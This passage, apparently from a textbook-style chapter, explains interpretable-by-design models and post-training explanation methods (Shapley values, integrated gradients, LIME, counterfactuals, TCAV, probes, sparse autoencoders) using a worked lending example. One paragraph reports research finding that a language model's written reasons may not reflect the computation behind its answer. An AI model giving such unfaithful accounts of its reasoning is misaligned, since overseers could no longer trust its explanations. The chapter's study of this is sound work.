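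Other organisations could in principle replace their model but lack the staff. Madsen and colleagues (2024) write that companies that assess loans and insurance risks mostly use post-training explanations, because they seldom have people who can develop a custom interpretable model. Their options are then a basic interpretable model, such as a decision tree, or a more capable off-the-shelf neural network. Researchers who design interpretable models are also always trying to catch up, because most of the field works only on predictive performance.

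Retraining may also be far too expensive. Leonelli argues that Rudin wrote when organisations could still choose between a black box and an interpretable model, and that large language models have removed this choice in many domains: "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree." This is true of a benefits office or hospital that rents access to a language model, but not quite true of the companies that train such models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 8 billion parameters that the company Guide Labs trained to be interpretable by design. Its pre-training took 1.2 trillion tokens, so few users of language models could do the same.

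Some owners want to keep their models secret. Rudin points out that a company charging for each prediction could lose its profits if customers switched to a simple formula that anyone could copy, and she thinks only policy can overcome this obstacle.

The strongest reason to explain a fixed model seems to be that some questions are about that particular model. Someone the lender refused last year wants to know why last year's model led to that refusal, and building a better model this year would not explain it. Regulators and journalists who audit a model from outside also need to understand the model that was used, but they have to be careful about who supplies the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that local explanations are ambiguous enough for a model's owner to undetectably choose whichever one suits the owner's interests.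 It also argues that an auditor would typically do better to test the model's decisions directly.

### Two tests for the boundary

Some methods for language models are harder to assign to one approach or the other than the examples so far. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) propose a test in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*. A method counts as intrinsic, their term for interpretable by design, if its interpretable components lie on the critical computation path, so that modifying them directly alters the output. The surrogate g fails this test because the lender could change the 30 in g to 300 and every applicant would get the same result as before. It would pass if the lender used g to make the decisions.

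The test is simple to apply, but it only works if someone has already identified the components as interpretable. Every neuron in an ordinary network lies on the path to the output, and researchers do change a fixed model's output by altering its neurons. Gao and colleagues still class that work as post-training explanation.

Guide Labs sets out five stricter conditions for an *attribution*, a set of numbers for how much each input or concept contributed to an output. The attribution is judged by *interventions*, which are deliberate changes to an input or an activation. A *concept* here is an idea people recognise, such as sarcasm or state elections, that the model's activations may represent.

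| Condition | What it requires | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Nativeness | The variables that get the credit are part of the computation that produces the output | A surrogate credits race, but the model has no such input |
| Agreement | The attribution predicts the effect of an intervention, within a stated tolerance | The surrogate g predicts 30 more points for low debt, and the applicant gets 50 |
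| Validity | Training prepared the model for the kind of intervention in question | Someone blanks out words, but the model has never met text with gaps |
| Interpretation | The label on a variable accurately describes what it encodes | A variable labelled "sports" also carries information about gender |
| Coverage | The named variables account for at least a stated share of the prediction, and the rest is reported | Named concepts supply a tenth of the output, and an unlabelled remainder supplies nine tenths |

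Guide Labs wrote these conditions for its own model, so they naturally favour its design. They are still useful, because a critic can check each one separately and say where an explanation fails. They also define interpretability relative to a question, so a model can meet all five for "which words mattered?" and none for "which concepts mattered?". Guide Labs does not suggest that people could understand every neuron of a model that passes. The developer also chooses the tolerance and the required share, and lenient choices make the conditions easy to meet.

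Guide Labs concedes that post-training methods can in principle succeed, but it objects that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so nothing ensures that an explanation of the trained model will be faithful. That seems a fair description of how explaining a fixed model differs from building an interpretable one.

#### Attention weights

Many language models use *attention*, a step that combines the activations at different positions in a text into a weighted average. Researchers have often read the weights as the importance of the words at those positions. Changing the weights changes the output, so they pass the test of Gao and colleagues. But Madsen and colleagues explain that in the classic attention models, a black-box network processes the text before attention is applied and can mix information between positions. In "the film was not good", the activation at "good" may already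 include the effect of "not". A large weight at that position would then accurately describe the activation's share of the average, but it would be misleading as a measure of how important the word "good" is.

Under the five conditions, the weights are native, but labelling them as word importance fails the interpretation condition, and they may not predict what happens when someone deletes a word. People can therefore misread a part of a model that a developer designed to be readable.

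#### A bottleneck added to a finished network

A *concept bottleneck* is a layer of named concepts through which a model's prediction has to pass. Suppose a hospital has a trained network for reading X-rays, and its engineers attach a bottleneck that estimates concepts such as "fluid in the lung" from the network's activations and computes a diagnosis from those estimates. If doctors keep using the original network's diagnosis, the bottleneck is a surrogate, however elaborate it is. The hospital has a new model if doctors use the bottleneck's diagnosis instead, because the diagnosis they rely on then passes through the concepts.

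The new model would be only partially interpretable, because doctors could see how the concepts produced the diagnosis but not how the network got from pixels to concepts. If the last step is a plain sum, each concept's contribution is exact, which satisfies the requirements of nativeness and agreement. The interpretation requirement is less certain to be met, because "fluid in the lung" might also encode which hospital took the image.

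Developers often also add a side channel that carries information around the bottleneck to preserve accuracy. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the distinction less clear, and they classify such hybrids as intrinsic designs that lose some fidelity. The coverage condition handles hybrids better because it depends on how much of the prediction bypassed the concepts. If most of it did, the sum is still exact but explains very little. Guide Labs says its recipe also applies when developers adapt a finished model, but with weaker guarantees than when they impose the constraints from the start.

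#### A model trained to state its reasons

Developers can train a language model to write out reasons along with its answer. Reasons written after the answer play no part in computing it. If the model writes the reasons first, they become part of the text from which it computes the answer. But that text also includes the question, so the model may get the answer directly from the question and bypass the reasons.

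Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasons by changing those reasons. In one experiment that Madsen and colleagues describe, Lanham and colleagues edited facts in a model's written reasoning, for example from "2+2=4" to "2+3=5", to see if the answer changed. The results depended on the model and the task. Of the five conditions, agreement is most in doubt, because ordinary training does not require the written reasons to match the computation behind the answer. Rewarding a model for reasons that people like does not fix this, and may only make the reasons more convincing. Training a model to explain itself is therefore not enough to make it interpretable by design.

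### Middle ways

Some researchers no longer choose between the two approaches. Leonelli proposes keeping the language model but having a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables with explicit probabilities linking them, make the decision. In a benefits office, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency from an applicant's documents. The network would then work out eligibility, and a language model would put the result into words. Experts would specify the diagram in advance, so an applicant could challenge a particular link in it. The design has not been tested, and Leonelli regards the translation from free text to the diagram's variables as unsolved. If the language model misread a document, the decision would be wrong even though its reasoning could be read.

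Madsen and colleagues propose changing how a model is trained without restricting its form. Apart from self-explaining models, which have the difficulties just described, they discuss two ways to do this. One is to train the model so that a particular explanation method becomes faithful when applied to it. Early versions trained a predicting model together with a second network that selected the important parts of the input, but the second network often learned to encode the prediction in its selection. For example, if it could pass on only one word of a film review, it might pass on "the" for every good review and "a" for every bad one. The predicting model would learn this code and score well, although neither word had anything to do with the film. Later versions train the two separately, or replace the second network with a simple algorithm that people can understand.

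The other way is to build a model whose explanations are easy to check. An obvious way to check a list of important words is to delete them and see whether the prediction changes. But an ordinary model is trained on little text with gaps, so its prediction might change just because the input is unusual. Researchers have dealt with this by retraining the model on text with the words removed, which takes a lot of computation and measures a different model from the one in question. Andreas Madsen and colleagues instead modified the training of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, so that text with missing words became a normal input. Deleting words then became a fair test of the model itself, and it took little enough computation that software could search for the explanation that scored best. Madsen and colleagues report that this gave state-of-the-art faithfulness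 with no loss of performance.

In 2024 the method worked only for models that learn by filling in hidden words. Guide Labs, in work that Madsen co-authored, has since extended the idea to the pre-training of a model that generates text. The 2024 paper places the method outside both established approaches, because training takes interpretability into account but does not restrict the model's form. Guide Labs instead gives it as an example of inherent interpretability, because training prepared the model for the intervention that the explanation relies on. Both descriptions are reasonable, as long as the second is taken to cover only which words mattered. The modified RoBERTa is still as much a black box as before with respect to which concepts it used.

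## How is a fixed model explained after training?

How to explain a fixed model depends on what someone wants to know about it. A loan applicant may ask which facts affected the decision, or what would have to be different to change it. A doctor may ask whether a network that grades eye scans responds to the signs that doctors use. A researcher may ask what information a layer holds. Each question has its own methods, and methods that answer the same question can give different numbers for the same decision.

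### Dividing the credit for a score

The most direct way to find out whether an input mattered is to remove it. The invented lender gives an applicant with adequate income and low debt a score of 80. Without adequate income the score would be 20, so income seems to be worth 60 points. Without low debt it would be 30, so low debt seems to be worth 50. Those add up to 110, but an applicant with both features scores only 70 points more than one with neither.

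The extra 40 points are the bonus for having both features. Removing one feature at a time counts this bonus twice, because losing either feature loses all of it. Adding one feature at a time to an applicant with neither leaves the bonus out, since income adds only 20 points and low debt only 10. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) notes that a feature's contribution to a model's predictive power also generally depends on which other features are already present.

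The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides joint winnings among players. It averages a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could arrive. With "neither feature" as the baseline, there are two orders:

| Order of arrival | Points from income | Points from low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 10 = 20 | 80 − 30 = 50 |
| Low debt first | 80 − 20 = 60 | 20 − 10 = 10 |
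| Average | 40 | 30 |

The averages sum to the 70-point gain because each order accounts for 70 points. Averaging splits the bonus equally, so income gets its own 20 points plus 20 from the bonus, and low debt gets its own 10 points plus the other 20.

For more features, let F be the set of all features and v(S) the model's output when only the features in S are present. The Shapley value of feature i is:

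φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S are added before i. With two features in total, it is always 1/2.

Both 60 and 40 are correct. An applicant who is about to lose their job should look at the 60, because their score would fall by that much. The 40 is the job's share under one way of dividing a gain of 70 between two features that produced part of it jointly.

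In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP, a widely used method, on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three requirements. First, the numbers plus a base value must sum to the model's output. Second, a feature that is missing from the input must get zero. Third, if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other features, its number must not fall.

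This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values to other ways of giving each feature one number, but it does not show that one number per feature is enough. The additive formula from the previous section, 40 × I + 30 × D, approves some people whom the lender's model refuses. Yet for the applicant with both features, the two models have the same Shapley values, 40 and 30, so anyone who saw only those values could not tell the models apart.

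The numbers also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. SHAP normally starts from the model's average output instead of an applicant with neither feature. Suppose the four kinds of applicant are equally common, so the average score is 35. Learning only that someone has adequate income raises the expected score to 55, learning only that they have low debt raises it to 50, and learning both raises it to 80. Averaging each feature's contribution over the two orders now gives income 25 points and low debt 20, which sum to the 45 points between the average applicant and this one.

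Averaging is harder if features are related, as income and debt usually are. Lundberg and Lee define the expected output using only people who share the known features, but they often assume that features are independent to make the calculation practical. The software then runs the model on made-up applicants with unlikely combinations of features, and its outputs for them may not mean much.

Cost is another problem. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice software samples them.

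### Gradients and integrated gradients

A photograph has far too many pixels for this kind of accounting, but a gradient covers all of them at once. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear model, where the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixels and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A neural network is not linear, but very close to one particular photograph it behaves almost as if it were, with the gradient in place of the weights:

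w = ∂S/∂I, computed at the photograph I₀

Here S is the logit for the class in question. A *saliency map* shows the size of w at each pixel, taking the largest value across the channels if the image is in colour. Computing it takes only one backward pass through the network.

The maps do contain some information about where objects are. Simonyan and colleagues used them to locate objects in an international competition, with a network trained only on image labels. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained on object positions.

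For the applicant with both features, the gradient is 60 for income and 50 for low debt, which matches the drop in score from removing each in turn. They match because the lender's formula is linear in each feature when the other is held fixed. Neural networks are rarely this simple, and a gradient describes only the effect of a tiny change. Suppose another lender gives one point for every £1,000 of income up to £50,000. An applicant earning £80,000 gets 50 points for income, but the gradient is zero because earning slightly more or less wouldn't change the score.

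Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, consider this a basic failure. If an input and its baseline differ in one feature and get different outputs, they argue, that feature should get some of the credit. Their alternative, *integrated gradients*, works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline x′, such as a completely black image.
2. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the real input x, changing all features together.
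3. Compute the gradient at many points along the line and average it.
4. Multiply each feature's average gradient by how far that feature moved.

As a formula, the attribution to feature i of a model F is:

(xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the lender's model, income and low debt both rise from 0 to 1 along the line. The gradient for income rises steadily from 20 to 60, so its average is 40, and the gradient for low debt rises steadily from 10 to 50, so its average is 30. For the applicant earning £80,000, the path from zero income includes the range where more income still adds points, so the method credits income with the full 50 points.

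The attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the input and the baseline, a property called *completeness*. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points on the line usually bring the sum within 5% of this difference. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is off.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree about the lender's model but can disagree about other models. Suppose a lender offers the smaller of two limits, which are £1,000 and £3,000 for one applicant, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes all £1,000 to the smaller limit, because that limit determines the loan at every point on the path from the baseline. Shapley values attribute £500 to each limit, because the loan stays at zero until the second limit is raised from the baseline, and each limit comes second in half of the orderings. Sundararajan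 and colleagues use an example of this form and concede that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective.

They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its family to treat interchangeable features alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. It gives four corrected sets of conditions, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a defined class of methods. Even when such a theorem is correct, people still have to choose which conditions to require.

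The method also leaves the choice of baseline to its users. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets exactly zero credit, whatever it shows, because its value is the same in the baseline and the image. That could matter in an X-ray, where dark areas may be informative. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for a baseline that gives a score near zero and contains no signal. They point out that the score alone is not enough, since someone could make tiny changes to a picture of a microscope so that it scores zero for "elephant".

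Attributions have helped developers find faults in trained networks. In a network that classified questions by the type of answer they needed, the attributions mostly highlighted sensible phrases, such as "how many" for a number. But the network also treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. In a chemistry network, several atoms in one molecule received identical attributions although they were bonded to different atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

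### LIME

Some owners will let outsiders run a model but not compute its gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME, which stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, to need only the model's outputs. It fits a surrogate that has to be accurate only near one input:

1. Describe the input as a list of parts that people recognise, such as the words in an email or patches of similar pixels in a photograph.
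2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear formula with at most K parts to the model's outputs, making the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

The coefficients of the fitted formula are the explanation. In the experiments on text, K was at most 10. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes in 2016.

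The loan applicant has only four possible versions, counting the original. If the original has a weight of 1, the versions missing one feature 1/3 each, and the version missing both 1/9, LIME gives income 50 points and low debt 40. With equal weights, it would give them 40 and 30. As the weights of the altered versions shrink towards zero, the results approach 60 and 50. The explanation therefore depends on σ, and nothing in the lender's model determines what σ should be.

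Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are heuristic, and derive weights that make the same regression return Shapley values. Their version, Kernel SHAP, gives infinite weight to the complete input and to the baseline, so the fitted formula must match the model exactly at both. The regression again gives 40 and 30. So LIME and SHAP can be the same procedure with different settings.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion, so this single explanation was enough to raise the suspicion that the classifier used a shortcut. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

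"Why Should I Trust You?" also reports an experiment with a deliberately bad classifier, trained on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Twenty-seven graduate students who had studied machine learning saw ten of its predictions. At first, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue and 10 trusted the classifier. After LIME highlighted the influential patches, 25 mentioned snow and 3 trusted it. Because the same students answered both times, a second look could explain some of this large improvement.

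LIME can only attribute a prediction to the parts of the input it removes, which in an image are patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". That label depends on the tone of the whole photograph, so a list of patches cannot explain it.

### One applicant, six answers

For the applicant who scores 80, the methods so far give these attributions:

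| Method | Income | Low debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature at a time | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| Gradient at the applicant | 60 | 50 | 110 |
| LIME with weights 1, 1/3 and 1/9 | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Integrated gradients, from neither feature | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Shapley values, from neither feature | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Shapley values, from the average applicant | 25 | 20 | 45 |

Every row is a correct calculation on the same four-row model. A statement such as "income contributed 40 points" is incomplete without the method and the baseline. In every row, income mattered more than low debt, and that ranking may be all some users need. In larger models, though, the ranking can also differ between methods.

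Even a complete statement may reveal little about anyone else's application. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove that for broad classes of complex models, several common kinds of explanation for a single prediction do not narrow down how the model treats other inputs. This limit is related to faithfulness, which the next section covers.

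### What would have to change

A refused applicant may have little use for a division of points. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling such people how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change, which it calls a *counterfactual explanation*. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is refused a loan and told that an income of £45,000 would have been enough.

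Finding a counterfactual is like training in reverse. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters, while this search holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input. It looks for a new input x′ that minimises:

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired output and d is the distance from the real input x. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. To calculate d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the size of each feature's change by how much that feature typically varies, then adding up the results. This tends to produce counterfactuals that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to act on.

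The choice of distance strongly affects the explanation. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then searched for the smallest changes to each student's data that would bring the predicted grade to the average. With unscaled distances, the search raised one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With scaled distances, it raised that average to 2.9 and gave the student a much higher entrance exam score.

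The network's inputs included race, and the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different result.

### Which concepts mattered

People often want to ask about concepts that are not inputs to the model, such as "human", which no pixel represents. In Kim's example of a photograph labelled as a cash machine, a saliency map may highlight the person standing in front of the machine. The map does not show whether the network responded to the concept of a human or to the person's glasses, or whether it responds the same way to other photographs of cash machines. Looking through maps one at a time is a poor way to reach a conclusion about a whole class.

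Kim and colleagues designed *testing with concept activation vectors*, or TCAV, for questions of this kind. The user defines a concept by supplying examples of it, which need not come from the training data. To test whether stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras, the procedure is:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run both sets through the fixed network and record the activations at one layer.
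3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. Its boundary is a flat surface through the space of possible activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped examples. This is the *concept activation vector*.
5. For each zebra picture, compute how fast the zebra logit would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the vector.
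6. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the logit would rise.

The quantity in the fifth step is a *directional derivative*. If a is the layer's activations for a picture, h the function from those activations to the zebra logit, and v the concept vector with length one, then:

sensitivity = limit, as ε shrinks to zero, of [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v

For example, a layer with only two neurons might have a stripes vector of (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient of the zebra logit for one picture is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so a little more stripiness would raise the logit. For another picture the gradient might be (1, −2), which gives a sensitivity of −1.0. If 90 out of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity, the TCAV score is 0.9.

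The score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept that raises the logit by a tiny amount in every picture would score 1. A score of 0.9 therefore does not mean that stripes account for 90% of the decision. Kim and colleagues note that users could measure the size of the sensitivities instead.

A linear classifier will produce a vector for any set of pictures, even a meaningless one. To guard against this, the researchers repeat the whole procedure, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random pictures each time. They use a t-test to check whether the scores differ reliably from 0.5, the value expected if the concept were as likely to lower the logit as to raise it, and discard concepts that fail. In one layer of a widely used image network, dots appeared important for zebras until this test ruled them out.

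The test cannot show that the vector stands for what its user thinks it does. If every striped example were a piece of clothing, the vector might partly stand for fabric. Users can check this by sorting new pictures by how closely their activations line up with the vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Users can also train the classifier to separate stripes from dots and mesh instead of from random pictures, which isolates what is particular to stripes.

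For two widely used image networks, TCAV gave many unsurprising results, such as the importance of red for fire engines. It also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and that one racial group was relevant to "ping-pong ball". The labels the networks had learned to predict did not include gender or race.

#### The captioned images

To test TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues made a dataset of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with a caption written on each picture. They trained four networks, varying how often a random word replaced the correct caption. Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to estimate which it had used. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have relied on the picture.

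All four networks relied more on the picture than the caption when classifying taxis. Which one they relied on more for cucumbers depended on how unreliable the captions had been in training. The TCAV scores closely followed this pattern in both classes.

The researchers then asked 50 people recruited online to use saliency maps to rate how important the picture and the caption were to a network, and to say how confident they were. Each person saw maps for one of two networks, made with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the maps of several noisy copies of a picture. People identified the more important concept 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The two kinds of map never both led people to the correct concept.

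The result is good evidence against reading saliency maps by eye, at least for questions like this one, but weaker evidence about how the two methods compare. The participants saw no TCAV scores, and the researchers had already chosen the two concepts for TCAV to compare. Choosing those concepts is a large part of the problem. The study also covered only three classes and two kinds of map.

#### Grading eye disease

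Diabetic retinopathy is a treatable complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Doctors grade it from 0 to 4 by looking for particular signs in photographs of the retina. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that does this grading, and for one eye the method attributed the network's grade to a few spots that appeared to be lesions. A map of these attributions shows a doctor where to look in one photograph, but not which signs the network generally associates with a grade.

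Kim and colleagues used TCAV to score the signs directly in a network that was about 85% accurate. For level 4, the most severe, the scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level, such as scars from laser treatment, and low for a sign they don't associate with it. For level 1, the score was high for microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that doctors expect at that stage, but it was also fairly high for a sign more typical of level 2.

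This may help explain why the network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor who reviewed the results said she would want to tell the model to give that sign less weight at level 1. Her response illustrates what a concept-based explanation can offer an expert, but it is only one doctor's review, and the researchers did not report changing the model to see whether its grading improved.

### What a layer contains: linear probes

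Researchers also use the classifier in TCAV's third step without the derivative, to find out what information is present at some point in a network. They call it a *linear probe*. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares probes to thermometers placed at many points in a machine.

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the fixed network and records the activations h at one layer. The probe then learns its own weights W and b to predict the label:

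prediction = softmax(Wh + b)

Softmax turns the probe's raw scores into probabilities, as in a language model. Training adjusts only the probe's W and b, leaving the network unchanged. Each layer's probe is then tested for accuracy on held-out examples. A probe can be trained to predict any label. *LPASS* (2025) describes placing a probe after every layer of a language model, for instance to predict how many lines a piece of code has.

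Alain and Bengio put simple classifiers, called probes, into ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. A layer cannot add information about the photograph that the previous layer lacked, so the error falls because later layers make the information easier for a simple classifier to use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a printout of the numbers in its file. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person could not quickly recognise the lion from it.

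A probe's high accuracy does not show that the network learned anything. In a small network for reading handwritten digits, probes had an error of 8% on the raw pixels and 2% on later layers while the network's weights were still random. To show that training produced a representation, a researcher has to compare a probe on the trained network with one on an untrained copy.

A probe also doesn't show whether the network uses what the probe finds, as Gao and colleagues point out. A lender's network might encode applicants' sex in some layer without using that information in any decision. TCAV also tests whether the output is sensitive to the probe's direction.

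### Finding features without naming them first: sparse autoencoders

Probes and TCAV can only detect concepts that researchers choose in advance. Studying what activates each neuron avoids this limit, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from the hypothesis of *superposition*, which holds that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. These directions overlap, but they interfere little with each other as long as only a few features are active at once.

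A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to recover those directions. Its training data are activations x, recorded while the fixed language model processes a large amount of text. It first turns each x into a longer list of feature values c, and then tries to rebuild x from that list:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some degree. Each f is a feature's direction, and the directions are the rows of M. With twice as many features as activations, an autoencoder for a layer of 512 numbers has 1,024 features. Training minimises:

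‖x − x̂‖² + α × (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

The first part penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises feature activity. Suppose x is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild x exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, with a total activity of 7, or as 5 times the third, with a total activity of 5. The activity penalty favours the single feature. Cunningham and colleagues keep every direction at length one, because otherwise the autoencoder could lower this penalty by making the directions longer and the feature values smaller.

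This procedure does not show what a feature means. To find out, Cunningham and colleagues gave GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, passages of text that activated a feature and had it write a description. They then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activity on other text. The feature's score is the correlation between its predicted and actual activity. Among the first five features in one layer, "the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, legal terms scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. The last description sounds as reasonable as the others, but the predictions based on it were negatively correlated with the feature's actual activity.

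In the early layers, the features still scored much better on average than individual neurons. The advantage shrank in later layers and had almost disappeared by the last one. The researchers suggest that features in the later layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them, and their scoring method did not account for those effects.

The researchers examined the effects of some features by hand. One feature was active mainly on apostrophes. Subtracting it from the model's activations mainly lowered the logit for "s" as the next token, as one would expect of a feature that helps produce words like "let's". Other features responded to apostrophes in different settings, such as "we'll" and "don't". An intervention like this is better evidence of what a feature does than a label written from examples.

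*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes much the same procedure, with the language model frozen and far more features than activations. It gives the same two ways to interpret a feature: looking at the inputs that activate it most and intervening along its direction. The autoencoder reconstructs the activations only approximately, so whatever it misses has no feature or label, even if the language model uses it.

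## How can anyone tell whether an explanation is true to the model?

The lender's staff can check any explanation of their model against a table with four rows. Researchers who study neural networks rarely have known correct answers to check against.

Researchers test explanations indirectly. They can train a network on data in which a cue of their choosing predicts the label, then check whether the explanation identifies that cue, as Kim and colleagues did with captions. They can also use the explanation to predict what a change to the input or the activations will do, then make the change and compare. A third test is to replace the network's weights with random numbers, which should change any explanation that depends on them.

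All of these tests can mislead. A planted cue may be easier to find than a natural one, and the network that learned it is not one anyone wants to use. A changed input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the network's response to it may be weak evidence of how it treats normal inputs. An explanation may change when the weights change and still describe them wrongly.

An explanation can also be perfectly faithful but useless. Günther and colleagues give the example of one that simply repeats the prediction.

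### Scrambling the network

In 2018 researchers often judged saliency maps by whether they looked sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed that this could be badly misleading. They took a network that recognises objects in photographs, randomised its weights layer by layer from the last to the first, and made new maps at every stage.

Plain gradient maps changed, as they should, and so did maps from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to mark broad regions of a picture. But maps from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. The map for a photograph of a bird still clearly showed the bird, although the network could no longer recognise anything. An edge detector, which marks outlines without any training,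 produced very similar pictures.

With integrated gradients, the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost as soon as the last layers were randomized, but the pixels with the strongest attributions stayed in much the same places. The method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value, so the shape of the bird remains visible whatever the gradients are. Anyone who looked only at the strength of the attributions could have mistaken the scrambled network for the trained one.

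The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned nothing general about what a handwritten 0 looks like, yet guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made the test look less decisive by finding that its results depend on the data. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, maps of two very different networks may both highlight the object, and both may be right. Guided backpropagation passed the test on pictures with several objects, only one of which determined the label. This does not vindicate the maps that failed in 2018, but a method should not be rejected for all pictures because it fails on one kind.

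Randomisation has since become a standard check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), for example, applies it to a new image model and finds that the maps change a great deal. This shows that the maps depend on the weights, but a map could do that and still highlight the wrong regions. The paper therefore goes too far in taking the change as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model uses.

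### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

A hospital needs to know whether an explanation would reveal a shortcut that its staff do not suspect, which is harder to establish. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by planting shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They gave the training images of one class a visual cue, which was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched more than 85% of its predictions to that class, and as sound if every cue switched fewer than 10%.

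When the images contained the tag, the maps for the faulty hand network highlighted it. The researchers scored each map's similarity to an ideal map that showed only the tag, where identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. Maps from four attribution methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for the faulty network, but they also scored between 0.46 and 0.61 for a sound network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag was therefore weak evidence that a network used it. None of the four methods reliably revealed the blur.

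TCAV gave fewer false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only for ordinary medical concepts, they could not statistically distinguish its results for the faulty networks from those for the sound ones.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed network, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They warned some of the participants about possible shortcuts. These are the median answers for a faulty network:

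| Explanation | Participants not warned | Participants warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |

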